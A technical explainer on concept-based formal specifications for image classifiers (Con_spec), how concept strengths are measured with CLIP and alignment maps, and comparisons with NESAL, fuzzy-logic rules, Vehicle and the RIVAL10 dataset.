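# Concept-based specifications for neural classifiers and their relation to concept activation vectors

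## What is being checked when a classifier is tested against concepts?

A concept-based specification is a logical statement that describes a neural network classifier in terms of concepts, which are named, human-understandable properties of an input. The classifier is a function that takes an image as a list of numbers, returns one score per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. For example, a specification might require that whenever the network predicts "truck", the concept "wheels" is more strongly present in the image than the concept "ears". *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to introduce a small formal language for such statements and a way to check them by machine.

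Ordinary testing can show that a network correctly labels a photograph "truck", but not whether the network has learned what a truck looks like. Testing against concepts is meant to address that question.

### Why accuracy does not settle it

Classifiers are usually evaluated by their accuracy on a test set, a collection of labelled images not used in training. Developers normally create the test set by splitting a larger collection at random, so it shares the regularities of the training images. Suppose nearly every truck in the collection is on a road and almost nothing else is. A network that detects asphalt would then score about as well as one that detects trucks, and testing on more images from the same collection would not reveal the difference.

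*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. In its toy example, a network must tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit those images: classifying by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. The network learned position. It did very well on new images with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing when the experimenters moved the shapes.

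Classifiers can also rely on incidental cues in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues cite networks that recognise cows on grassland but not on a beach. They also cite a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The detector had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the scan, and much of its accuracy came from combining this with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

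Images that differ systematically from the training data can expose a shortcut, as the moved stars did, but someone has to suspect a particular shortcut, such as position or grass, before they can build the test. With a concept-based specification, a person instead writes down which concepts should accompany the prediction "truck", and a program checks whether they do.

### Where in the network to look

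To check anything about wheels, one first needs a place in the network to look for them. Mangal and colleagues, following earlier work, treat a classifier as two functions in sequence. The encoder turns the image into a vector, the embedding, and the head turns the embedding into class scores:

scores = head(encoder(image))

In a convolutional network, the convolutional layers usually serve as the encoder and the fully connected layers after them as the head. The truck classifier that Mangal and colleagues studied is a ResNet18, a standard image network with 18 layers. Its encoder turns a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which is a list of 150,528 numbers, into an embedding of 512 numbers. Its head is a single linear layer, which computes a score for each of ten classes by multiplying the 512 numbers by 512 weights, adding up the products and adding a constant. The head receives no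 other information about the image, so the presence of wheels can affect the scores only through those 512 numbers.

Comparing embeddings calls for a measure of how alike two vectors are. The common choice is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching components, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The value runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (a right angle) to −1 (opposite directions). Take a two-dimensional embedding z = (4, 3), whose length is √(16 + 9) = 5, and let (1, 0) stand for wheels and (0, 2) for ears. Then:

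cos(z, wheels) = (4·1 + 3·0) / (5·1) = 0.8

cos(z, ears) = (4·0 + 3·2) / (5·2) = 0.6

By this measure, wheels are more strongly present in the image than ears. The embedding's length does not affect the comparison, so an embedding of (8, 6) would give the same two values.

### The assumption that a concept is a direction

That calculation relied on the assumption that one fixed vector can represent "wheels" in every image. This assumption about networks is usually called the "linear representation hypothesis". Its strong version, that networks represent every feature they use as a direction, looks false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is much harder to refute but less useful, because finding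 a direction for one concept is no evidence that another concept has one. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim that a feature is a direction has a definite meaning only for a given model, layer, definition of the feature and dataset.

Most of the evidence in that survey comes from language models. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) ran a more direct test for images in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, which examined 46 vision encoders. They studied changes such as "two" to "three" in several visually unrelated kinds of image, including handwritten digits and raised fingers. Within each kind of image, they paired each "two" with a nearby "three" and subtracted one embedding from the other. They then used cosine similarity to measure whether these differences were more aligned with each other than differences between randomly chosen pairs. The differences were more aligned in every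 combination of model and kind of image.

Sonthalia and colleagues then tested the direction they had found in one kind of image on another kind, where it beat chance in only 46.9 per cent of cases. For the change from dry to wet, the figure fell from 97.8 per cent within one kind of image to 18.3 per cent across kinds. For the change from ancient to modern, it fell from 100 to 81.7 per cent. Directions tended to transfer better across kinds of image in models trained on images together with text than in models trained on class labels.

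A vector for "wheels" might work for photographs of trucks but fail for line drawings of them. Mangal and colleagues also allow for a worse case, in which a network may entangle its concepts so that no direction corresponds to a given concept. Any method that measures the strength of a concept by a cosine can fail in either way.

### Testing and proving

A formal specification is a statement about a network that is precise enough to prove or disprove mathematically. In the yearly competition for programs that verify neural networks, it consists of a precondition and a postcondition, and every input that meets the precondition must produce an output that meets the postcondition (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A test runs the network on a finite number of examples and counts how many pass, whereas a proof covers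 all of the infinitely many points in a region.

With a linear head, such a proof can be done by hand. Suppose embeddings have two components, w₁ and w₂, and the truck score exceeds the car score by 2w₁ − w₂ + 1. In the rectangle where w₁ lies between 1 and 2 and w₂ lies between 0 and 2.5, this margin is smallest where w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2.5. There it is 2 − 2.5 + 1 = 0.5, so the truck score is higher throughout the rectangle. If the rectangle is extended to w₂ = 4, the margin at the corresponding corner is 2 − 4 + 1 = −1, which is a counterexample. Testing a hundred images whose embeddings all lie in the original rectangle would not reveal it.

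In practice, verifiers must analyze many nonlinear layers within a time limit, so they may return no answer instead of a proof or a counterexample. Many verification algorithms also assume exact real numbers, while computers run networks on rounded ones. Ladner and colleagues concede that a counterexample extremely close to the boundary may count as valid or not depending on numerical details of how the network runs. These details matter little when a property holds or fails by a wide margin.

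### What pixel bounds leave out

The usual specifications for image classifiers put bounds on changes to pixels. The standard one is local robustness: every image within a small distance ε of a given image gets the same class as that image. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, writes it for a whole set R of images, using the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences over all the input numbers:

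for all x in R and all x′: if Σ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ ε, then class(x) = class(x′)

A verifier can check this formula because it refers only to input numbers and output scores. The property is worth having, since changes too small for a person to notice can flip a network's prediction. But a network that relies on asphalt to classify images can also satisfy the formula, because such small changes leave the asphalt in the image.

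Expressing "has wheels" in terms of the input numbers would require a condition on all 150,528 of them that holds for exactly the images with wheels, whether the wheels are large or small, seen from the side or from behind, in sunlight or half in shadow. Bollig argues, using pictures of dogs and cats, that such a condition is incredibly hard to write down and that anyone who could do it would probably not need the network.

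The difficulty of formalising properties of image classifiers comes more from pixels than from formal logic. Bollig's examples of properties that can be formalised include a fairness condition for loan decisions, that the outcome must not depend on a sensitive feature such as gender. This condition is easy to write because gender is one of the input numbers, whereas no single pixel has such a meaning. Mangal and colleagues complain that existing verification methods handle only simple robustness properties in terms of pixels. This is too strong for neural network verification in general, as the fairness condition shows, but it seems roughly right for image classifiers.

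Requirements are written in words. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) gives the example "Always detect pedestrians" for an autonomous vehicle whose vision system receives only raw pixels.

*Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth and Schwalbe, 2025) uses stop signs as an example. A classifier should label anything red and octagonal as a stop sign, and should not give that label to anything that isn't octagonal. A small change to an image could leave the prediction "stop sign" in place while "octagonal" is no longer detectable inside the network. A robustness check would miss this failure because the predicted class hasn't changed, even though the network now predicts a stop sign without an octagon. Stating the rule requires a number for "octagonal" as well as one for "stop sign", and an ordinary classifier has no output for "octagonal".

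### A model that compares images with words

Those numbers can come from a vision-language model (VLM), which places images and texts in one vector space. Mangal and colleagues use CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues developed at OpenAI and described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has one encoder for images and one for texts, and both produce vectors of the same length.

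Radford and colleagues collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained CLIP's two encoders together on batches of N pairs. Each batch allows N² combinations of an image with a text, which is slightly more than a billion at their batch size of 32,768. Training raises the cosine similarity of the N genuine pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. Direction therefore matters by design in CLIP, and if training has succeeded, a picture of a truck lies closer in direction to "a photo of a truck" than to captions about other things.

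This is enough to classify images without any training for the task in hand, which Radford and colleagues call zero-shot classification:

1. Put each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a {label}."
2. Turn each sentence into a vector with the text encoder.
3. Turn the image into a vector with the image encoder.
4. Choose the class whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity with the image.

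On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the best CLIP model reached 76.2 per cent accuracy in this way. This matches the original ResNet-50, which was trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images, none of which CLIP used. Putting the class names in a sentence template alone added 1.3 percentage points over using bare names. Bare names can also be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for the bird and the machine called "crane".

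Captions can also describe concepts instead of classes. Mangal and colleagues write captions such as "a photo of a metallic object" and use the cosine similarity between the image and caption embeddings as the score for "metallic". These embeddings come from CLIP, and the truck classifier has its own embedding space, so they also fit a map from one space to the other. The score's reliability probably varies with the concept. Radford and colleagues found zero-shot CLIP quite weak at counting objects, recognising German traffic signs and judging the distance to the nearest car. CLIP can probably score "has wheels" reasonably well, but "has exactly six wheels" less reliably.

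### Three uses of concepts

Three of the ways to use concepts in checking or designing a classifier bear on the truck question. A specification, written in a language such as Mangal and colleagues' Con_spec, is a statement about concepts and predictions that is either true or false of a trained network over a stated set of inputs. TCAV starts from a concept activation vector (CAV), a direction learned from example images, and computes the share of a class's inputs for which moving the activation along that direction raises the class's score. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts and then computes the class from those predictions.

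## How is a specification over concepts written, and when is it true?

Con_spec has two kinds of elementary statement. A strength predicate such as wheels > ears compares two concepts in an image, and a class prediction such as predict(truck) gives the classifier's answer. Mangal and colleagues build everything else from these with "not", "and" and "or", so the whole grammar fits on one line:

E ::= >(x, con₁, con₂) | predict(x, c) | ¬E | E ∧ E | E ∨ E

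The vertical bars separate the five forms that an expression E can take. The letter x stands for an input image, con₁ and con₂ for names from a list of concepts, and c for a class. The symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or". Whoever writes the specification also draws up the list. Mangal and colleagues usually drop the x and write wheels > ears instead of >(x, wheels, ears).

The grammar doesn't include "implies" because "A implies B" is only an abbreviation for "not A, or B". It is false only when A is true and B is false.

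Each ordered pair of concept names gives a separate strength predicate. Mangal and colleagues used RIVAL10, a collection of 26,000 photographs in ten classes. It comes with 18 concepts, which give 18 × 18 = 324 predicates. Eighteen of these compare a concept with itself and are always false. Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) kept all 324 in a follow-up, *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, which tests the predicates on images and contains no proofs.

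### From one image to a whole scope

A formula has a truth value only for a particular classifier, a particular image and a particular concept representation map, rep. The map gives each concept a function that takes an image and returns a number, the concept's strength in that image. The rules are then short:

- con₁ > con₂ is true if the strength of con₁ is greater than the strength of con₂.
- predict(c) is true if c is the only class with the highest score.
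- "Not", "and" and "or" have their usual meanings.

A tie makes either kind of elementary statement false. For example, if wheels and ears are equally strong, neither wheels > ears nor ears > wheels is true.

The language doesn't specify how concept strengths are computed, so rep could even be a separate neural network for each concept. Dankworth and Schwalbe object that similarity to captions may fail to distinguish concepts that look alike, such as circle and octagon, and that the method uses only one layer of the network. Both objections concern the rep that Mangal and colleagues chose, which could be replaced without changing the grammar.

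Suppose some rep gives the following strengths for five photographs (the numbers are invented):

| Image | metallic | wheels | ears | Predicted class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.18 | truck |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.17 | car |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.25 | cat |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.21 | truck |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.14 | bird |

The formula "predict(truck) implies wheels > ears" is true for image 1, where both halves are true. It is also true for images 2, 3 and 5, because the classifier does not predict "truck" for them and an implication is true whenever its first half is false. It is false for image 4.

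A classifier satisfies a specification, relative to rep and an input scope B, if the formula is true for every input in B. The scope can be every possible input, a region, or a finite set of test images. The classifier in the table violates the truck specification over all five images but satisfies it if the scope leaves out image 4. It would also satisfy the specification over all five if a different rep ranked wheels above ears in image 4. A claim that a network satisfies a specification is therefore incomplete unless it names both the rep and the scope.

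"For every input" applies to the whole formula, including any negation, so a classifier can violate a specification without satisfying its negation. Over the five images, for example, the classifier satisfies neither predict(truck) nor "not predict(truck)".

### Which way the implication runs

Here are some formulas with their English readings:

- **predict(truck) implies wheels > ears.** Whenever the classifier predicts "truck", wheels are more strongly present than ears.
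- **wheels > ears implies predict(truck).** Whenever wheels are more strongly present than ears, the classifier predicts "truck". A correctly labelled car violates this if its wheels outrank its ears.
- **(predict(cat) or predict(dog)) implies ears > wheels.** Whenever the classifier predicts one of these two animals, ears are more strongly present than wheels.
- **(metallic > ears and wheels > ears) implies (predict(truck) or predict(car)).** Whenever metal and wheels both outrank ears, the classifier predicts one of the two vehicles.

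A formula of the first kind treats the concepts as a necessary condition for the class. Mangal and colleagues regard such formulas as formal explanations. If one holds, they argue, the network predicts "truck" for the "right" reasons. The formula may not justify that conclusion, since it requires only that the concepts accompany the prediction. Mangal and colleagues also tried to check formulas with the class on the right, but report results only for those with the class on the left.

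The same specification can be written with the class on either side of the implication. For example, "predict(truck) implies wheels > ears" is equivalent to "not (wheels > ears) implies not predict(truck)". Reversing the implication without negating both sides would change its meaning. Dankworth and Schwalbe prove more generally that any logical combination of concept statements and class statements can be written as one or more implications, joined by "and", with only concepts on the left and only classes on the right.

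### The trouble with hasCon

People often want to say that an image contains wheels, without comparing them with anything. For this Mangal and colleagues define hasCon(con), which is true if con is stronger than every other concept on the list. One of their examples is:

(hasCon(metallic) and hasCon(wheels) and not hasCon(ears)) implies (predict(truck) or predict(car))

The specification is meant to require that if an image has metal and wheels but no ears, a classifier choosing among cat, dog, bird, car and truck should predict car or truck.

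Read literally, though, the definition makes the example vacuously true. hasCon(metallic) requires metallic > wheels, while hasCon(wheels) requires wheels > metallic. These can't both hold, so the left-hand side of the implication is false for every image, whatever the classifier and rep. The implication is therefore always true, even for a classifier that labels every photograph "cat".

In practice, Mangal and colleagues typically restrict the comparison to concepts that are irrelevant to the input. In RIVAL10 they count a concept as relevant to a class if human annotators marked it in more than 70 per cent of that class's training images. Hu and colleagues list the relevant concepts for "truck" as wheels, text, metallic, rectangular, long and tall, which leaves twelve irrelevant ones. If metallic and wheels are each compared only with those twelve, hasCon(metallic) and hasCon(wheels) can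 both be true of the same image. In the invented table, where ears is the only irrelevant concept for a vehicle, both are true for images 1 and 2.

This removes the contradiction but does not fix the whole example. Relevance depends on the class, which is what the formula is supposed to conclude, so someone has to fix the comparison set in advance. An obvious choice is the concepts irrelevant to both truck and car. If the list holds only metallic, wheels and ears, this leaves nothing to compare ears with, and by convention an "and" with no members is true. For every image, hasCon(ears) is then true and "not hasCon(ears)" is false, so the specification is vacuous again. With all 18 concepts, hasCon(ears) would be true whenever ears ranked first among the twelve concepts in the comparison set, even if all twelve were faint.

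A workable reading is to compare each concept only with its own set of alternatives. Metallic and wheels are each compared with ears, and ears is compared with both of them. "Not hasCon(ears)" then follows from metallic > ears, so the example simplifies to the last formula in the list above, "(metallic > ears and wheels > ears) implies (predict(truck) or predict(car))".

That formula can be false, so it is not trivial. It is false for image 5, even though the classifier correctly labels the image "bird", because a strength predicate ranks two concepts without establishing that either is present. The photograph shows no metal, wheels or visible ears, but the three concepts still have faint strengths that can be ranked, and ears has the lowest.

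A concept classed as "irrelevant" may still be common in images of the class. Hu and colleagues leave tail off their list for cats, but under the 70 per cent rule this means only that annotators marked a tail in no more than 70 per cent of the cat photographs. Because tail counts as irrelevant, a cat with its tail in the foreground could fail hasCon(ears) even with its ears in plain view.

### Antecedents that are never true

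A specification can be vacuously true without a contradiction. For example, "predict(truck) implies wheels > ears" is vacuously true over any scope in which the classifier never predicts "truck". Mangal and colleagues pair each of the six relevant truck concepts with each of the twelve irrelevant ones, which gives 72 strength predicates for this class (522 for all ten classes). A classifier that had never learned to predict "truck" would satisfy all 72 resulting specifications.

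Con_spec can express a check for whether "A implies B" is vacuous: the specification "not A" over the same scope. If the classifier satisfies "not A", no input in the scope makes A true, so the implication is vacuous. If the classifier violates it, the counterexample is an input on which the original specification requires B to be true. With a finite set of test images, it is better to count how many make A true, because a single truck in five thousand photographs would be enough to pass the check.

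### What the language leaves out

Whether a Con_spec formula is true of an image depends only on the predicted class and the ranking of the concepts by strength. Halving every number in the table above would not change any formula's truth value. The language therefore cannot express absolute thresholds, such as "the strength of wheels is at least 0.22".

Because rep may be any function from images to numbers, there is a loophole. One could add an artificial concept, say "bar", with a strength of 0.22 in every image. The formula "(metallic > bar and wheels > bar) implies (predict(truck) or predict(car))" then applies only to images 1 and 2, so the bird no longer violates it. Mangal and colleagues use similarity scores that provide no such constant, because the similarity between an image and a caption varies with the image.

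Con_spec also ignores degrees of confidence. The predicate predict(truck) is true whether the classifier scores "truck" slightly or far above "car", and a formula is false whether it fails narrowly or badly. When Mangal and colleagues search for counterexamples, they add a violation measure, which is not part of Con_spec, to see how badly a predicate can fail.

Formulas also cannot express spatial relations. A concept has one strength for the whole image, so no formula can require the wheels to be underneath the truck. One could treat "wheels underneath a truck" as a concept with its own caption, but then rep would have to capture the spatial relation. Mangal and colleagues' suggestion to make "wheels and metallic" a single concept has a similar problem. The semantics does not tie the compound's strength to the strengths of wheels and metallic, so the compound could be weaker than ears in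 an image where both of its parts are stronger than ears.

Comparisons between two inputs are the hardest gap to work around. The grammar allows different variable names, but the semantics supply the same single image for all of them. Local robustness, which compares an image with slightly changed copies, is therefore out of reach. So is anything about time, such as a requirement that a pedestrian detected in one video frame still be detected in the next. (Later work turned to temporal logic for that.)

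### Predicates that are networks

Two years before Con_spec, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed using trained networks as the predicates of a specification. Their example is a network f that drives a car and should slow down at stop signs. Instead of describing stop signs in pixels, they train a second network g to recognise them. A property in their language, NESAL, has a precondition, a list of network runs and a postcondition:

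{x₁ = x₂}  y₁ ← f(x₁), y₂ ← g(x₂)  {y₂ = yes implies y₁ = decelerate}

In words: give both networks the same image, and if g answers "yes", f must decelerate.

The precondition can require x₁ and x₂ to be at most ε apart instead of equal. If f is run on both, the property is then local robustness. NESAL allows arithmetic on outputs, so a user can require a confidence above some threshold. A formula can also specify which inputs it applies to. Xie and colleagues do this with an autoencoder, a network that is trained to reproduce its input and tends to do this poorly on images unlike its training data. The property then applies only to images that the autoencoder reproduces with an error below ε.

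Con_spec cannot express any of these, while NESAL could in principle express whatever Con_spec can, as long as a network computes the strengths. But Con_spec takes less work to use. In Mangal and colleagues' version, a new concept needs a few captions, whereas in NESAL it needs a trained network, preferably with different training data and a different architecture from f, so that the two do not make the same mistakes. NESAL's prover must also analyze f and g together, starting from the pixels. To keep this tractable, Xie and colleagues shrank some of their images to 14 by 14 or 16 by 16 pixels, and their networks had one to three hidden layers of 5 to 35 neurons each.

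A result from Xie and colleagues shows why vacuity should be checked here too. They tested the property "if g recognises class c, then f predicts c" on ten kinds of German traffic sign. The verifier proved it for every network over all possible inputs, although no network had been trained to satisfy it. On handwritten digits, the same property failed in every run except one, which timed out. They attribute the success on traffic signs to the low resolution of the images. That may be right, but the property would also hold, vacuously, if g never recognised any class.

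### Truth by degrees

Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, wrote rules for networks that detect people in street scenes and other photographs. Their main rule is that heads and limbs belong to a person:

IsBodyPart(p) implies there is a pixel q such that IsPerson(q) and CloseBy(p, q)

The rule applies to every pixel p. IsPerson comes from the detector's output. IsBodyPart comes from small linear models attached to the detector's inner layers and trained to find eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles. CloseBy is a spatial relation whose value decreases as the distance between two pixels grows.

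All these statements have truth values between 0 and 1. In one of the fuzzy logics tested, "a implies b" has the value 1 − a + ab. If a pixel looks like an arm to degree 0.9 and like part of a person to degree 0.3, "arm implies person" has the value 1 − 0.9 + 0.27 = 0.37. A low value suggests that the detector has found an arm but missed the person it belongs to.

This language has thresholds, degrees of confidence and spatial relations, all of which Con_spec lacks, but it doesn't provide proof. Schwalbe and colleagues compute how well a rule holds on test images or during operation, and a high score doesn't guarantee that the rule holds on other images. They also needed annotated images to train the concept models, and they left the handling of time to future work.

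An implication with graded truth values can also be almost vacuously true. At a background pixel, a is close to 0, so the implication is close to 1 whatever the detector does. The two detectors scored between 0.975 and 0.994 when averaged over all pixels and test images, although 27.7 per cent of the images met the criterion of Schwalbe and colleagues for a missed person. Background pixels probably account for much of this discrepancy. Schwalbe and colleagues excluded such pixels when they looked for the worst images by hand.

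### Changing one thing in the picture

"Independent of changes to skin colour, the predicted class should stay the same" is a requirement about what should not matter to a classifier. Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2023), in *Deeper Notions of Correctness in Image-Based DNNs*, generate properties of this kind automatically from a given photograph:

1. A segmentation model finds the pixels that belong to an entity, such as a face or hair.
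2. A transformation defines the permitted changes to those pixels, for example recolouring a face within the range of human skin tones.
3. A postcondition states what the network must do on every changed image, such as keep its prediction.

A small network placed in front of the classifier applies the transformation, so the search for counterexamples runs over a few numbers for colour and intensity instead of over every pixel. A test on a network that classifies faces by gender used 8,417 photographs to make 8,417 properties about skin colour and the same number about hair colour. Attack programs found violations of 437 skin-colour properties (5.2 per cent) and 502 hair-colour properties (6.0 per cent). These are lower bounds, because the attacks can miss violations.

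Con_spec cannot state such a property, because the property compares a photograph with altered copies of itself. But each property of Toledo and colleagues applies to only one photograph, while a Con_spec formula can cover a whole region. Their properties also require a way to alter the entity realistically. Recolouring hair is feasible, but a realistic change of car model may alter the surrounding pixels too. And if the segmentation model picks the wrong pixels, a proof that the property holds gives a false guarantee.

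### A general-purpose language

Vehicle is a programming language for specifications of neural networks in general and has no built-in notion of a concept. *The Vehicle Tutorial* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The user defines terms such as "directly ahead" and "moving towards" and combines them into a requirement. Vehicle can produce several outputs from this specification: queries for a verifier, a loss function for retraining the network, or code for the proof assistant Agda, where the result can become part of a larger proof about the aircraft. Mangal and colleagues provide no comparable tool for Con_spec.

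Users of Vehicle can write "for all" and "there exists" themselves, and can use several networks, numeric thresholds and datasets. The check for vacuous truth, for instance, becomes an ordinary property: there exists an input in the scope for which the classifier predicts "truck". A Con_spec specification could be written roughly like this, where z is an embedding:

forall z . inScope z and predictsTruck z => strength z ! wheels > strength z ! ears

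Vehicle can express some properties that it cannot verify. Its documentation page *Verifying a specification* rules out verifying properties that place "there exists" inside "for all". This excludes a natural requirement about concepts, that for every image the classifier labels "truck", there exists a change to the wheels that makes the classifier no longer label it "truck". Con_spec cannot express this requirement.

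The same page requires a property to use its variables linearly, so x · x > 2 is not allowed. This rule may justify the lack of thresholds in Con_spec. If strength is a cosine, calculating it involves dividing by the length of the embedding, which is the square root of a sum of squares. That length cancels in wheels > ears, leaving a linear inequality, but it remains in "the strength of wheels is at least 0.22", which is therefore nonlinear.

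## How is the strength of a concept in an image measured?

A Con_spec formula ranks concepts by their strength in an image, which is given by the concept representation map, rep. Mangal and colleagues build two versions of rep from CLIP. The first applies CLIP's image encoder to the image. The second converts the tested classifier's embedding of the image into an estimate of CLIP's embedding. Only the second can show what the classifier has encoded, because the first gives the same score whichever classifier is being tested.

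### From captions to a number

With CLIP alone, the calculation has five steps:

1. Put the concept's name into a set of caption templates. Mangal and colleagues use 69, among them "a photo of a {}." and "a photo containing a {} object."
2. Turn each caption into a vector with CLIP's text encoder.
3. Average these vectors to get one vector for the concept, v(con).
4. Turn the photograph x into a vector with CLIP's image encoder.
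5. Take the cosine similarity of the two vectors.

In symbols:

rep(con)(x) = cos(CLIP(x), v(con))

Each caption for a concept gives a slightly different vector, so averaging the vectors reduces the effect of any one caption's wording. This method doesn't require anyone to mark concepts such as wheels in photographs.

The templates suit some concepts better than others. Filling them in gives "a photo of a wheels." and "a photo of a tall." For an adjective such as "tall", only the six templates that contain the word "object" make sense. CLIP learned from web captions, which are often ungrammatical too, so these errors may do little harm, but Mangal and colleagues do not compare different wordings.

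In *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026) list the use of the cosine as a measure of strength among their assumptions. CLIP's training gives this assumption some support, because it rewarded a high cosine between a photograph and its caption. But a web caption usually describes a whole picture, and Yang and colleagues note that an image embedding also summarises everything in the image, so the score for "wheels" may also depend on the road and the sky.

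### Carrying the classifier's embedding into CLIP's space

In principle one could use CLIP's own scores in specifications about ResNet18, the truck classifier. A proof would then have to cover CLIP's large image encoder as well as the whole classifier. Mangal and colleagues avoid this with an alignment map, which estimates CLIP's embedding z from the classifier's embedding w:

z = Mw + d

The function Mw + d is affine, where M is a 512 × 512 matrix and d is a vector of 512 numbers. The strength of a concept is now cos(Mw + d, v(con)).

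To find M and d, one runs both encoders on a set of training images and minimises the average squared distance between the estimate and CLIP's actual embedding:

average over x of ‖M·encoder(x) + d − CLIP(x)‖²

This amounts to 512 ordinary linear regressions, one for each component of CLIP's embedding. The images need no labels.

In a two-dimensional example, let w = (2, 1), let M have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 2), and let d = (1, 1). Then:

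z = (2 + 1 + 1, 0 + 2 + 1) = (4, 3)

If (1, 0) again stands for wheels and (0, 2) for ears, the cosines are 0.8 and 0.6, so wheels > ears is true. If CLIP's own embedding of the photograph is (3, 4), the squared error is only 1 + 1 = 2, but the cosines for that embedding are 0.6 and 0.8, so wheels > ears is false.

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) introduced the map in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* and restricted it to affine functions because a more flexible function might change the meaning of what it converts. The restriction helps, but an affine map can still mix any of the 512 components. If nearly every truck in the training images is on a road, a component that responds to asphalt helps predict CLIP's embedding of trucks, and the regression may use that component where a person would expect one that responds to wheels.

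Moayeri and colleagues fitted their maps on ImageNet, and a random fifth of its training images was roughly enough. They then classified images by comparing the converted embeddings with captions. Vision transformers trained without labels sorted photographs into 17 broad categories with 85 per cent accuracy. Most models named colours better than CLIP but were only marginally better than chance at reading digits.

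When fitted to class names instead of CLIP's image embeddings, the map did about 5 per cent better on tasks close to ImageNet but about 11 per cent worse on unrelated ones, such as recognising textures and shapes. Regression on image embeddings therefore seems the better choice for concept specifications, since concepts such as wheels and metal are not classes.

Mangal and colleagues define an ideal case, which they call faithful alignment. The two embedding spaces are faithfully aligned if there is a map such that

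map(encoder(x)) = CLIP(x) for every possible image x

Under faithful alignment, the two versions of rep give identical strengths, so every concept score equals CLIP's score regardless of the classifier's encoder. A classifier that had lost all information about wheels could not be faithfully aligned, because no map could restore that information. A defect in the encoder would therefore appear as a departure from faithful alignment, but so would an error in the map.

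### Other sources for the number

Dankworth and Schwalbe measure the strength of a concept without CLIP. They attach a small linear model, usually called a linear probe, to one of the classifier's hidden layers and train it to output a number between 0 and 1 for a concept such as "octagonal". The classifier's weights stay fixed. TCAV gets its concept directions from similar models. Another option is to use a separate network for each concept, as in the language NESAL.

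| Source of the score | Needed for a new concept | What the score depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP alone | Captions | The image, as CLIP encodes it |
| CLIP with alignment map | Captions, once the map exists | The classifier's embedding, the map and the captions |
| Linear probe | Images labelled for the concept | The classifier's activations in a chosen layer |
| Separate network | Labelled images and a full training run | The image, as the separate network encodes it |

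A probe stays closest to the classifier, and Dankworth and Schwalbe stress that a small labelled set can be enough to train one. It can still learn a shortcut, such as detecting asphalt instead of wheels, if its training images allow that. A separate network is further removed from the classifier, so its score for "wheels" may be excellent without showing whether the classifier has encoded them.

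### RIVAL10 and its 522 predicates

Mangal and colleagues tested their method on RIVAL10, a dataset that Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) introduced in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*. Each of its ten classes combines two ImageNet classes. It has about 21,000 training photographs and 5,000 test photographs, each with a yes-or-no label for each of the 18 concepts.

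The classifier is the ResNet18 introduced earlier. Its developers trained it on all of ImageNet, then trained its final layer on RIVAL10. The resulting classifier reaches 96.73 per cent accuracy on the test images. The VLM is a version of CLIP that uses the vision transformer ViT-B/16 as its image encoder. It reaches 98.79 per cent accuracy as a zero-shot classifier.

The 70 per cent rule for relevant concepts let Mangal and colleagues generate specifications without consulting experts, since every pair of a relevant and an irrelevant concept gives a predicate that should hold for the class. Hu and colleagues list the relevant concepts for all ten classes, from which the number of predicates follows:

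| Class | Relevant concepts | Predicates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| truck | wheels, text, metallic, rectangular, long, tall | 6 × 12 = 72 |
| car | wheels, metallic, rectangular | 3 × 15 = 45 |
| plane | wings, metallic, long, tall | 4 × 14 = 56 |
| ship | metallic, rectangular, wet, long, tall | 5 × 13 = 65 |
| cat | ears, colored-eyes, hairy | 3 × 15 = 45 |
| dog | long-snout, floppy-ears, ears, hairy | 4 × 14 = 56 |
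| equine | long-snout, ears, tail, mane, hairy | 5 × 13 = 65 |
| deer | long-snout, horns, ears, hairy | 4 × 14 = 56 |
| frog | wet | 1 × 17 = 17 |
| bird | wings, beak, patterned | 3 × 15 = 45 |
| Total | | 522 |

Some of these predicates are stranger than wheels > ears. For a truck, "long" should outrank "long-snout", for a cat, "ears" should outrank "floppy-ears", and for a frog, "wet" should outrank every other concept on the list.

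The labels behind the table are good but not perfect. Moayeri and colleagues report in the RIVAL10 paper that they hired crowd workers who had passed a test on 20 images, although Hu and colleagues credit the labels to domain experts. On check images with known answers, about one in five of the workers' marks was wrong (average precision 0.81), and they missed about one in six of the attributes that were there (average recall 0.84). A later pass removed false marks but did not look for missing ones. Misses can change the list near the 70 per cent threshold. For example, if 80 per cent of a class has an attribute and workers miss 16 per cent of the cases, they mark it in only 67 per cent of the images, and it is classed as "irrelevant".

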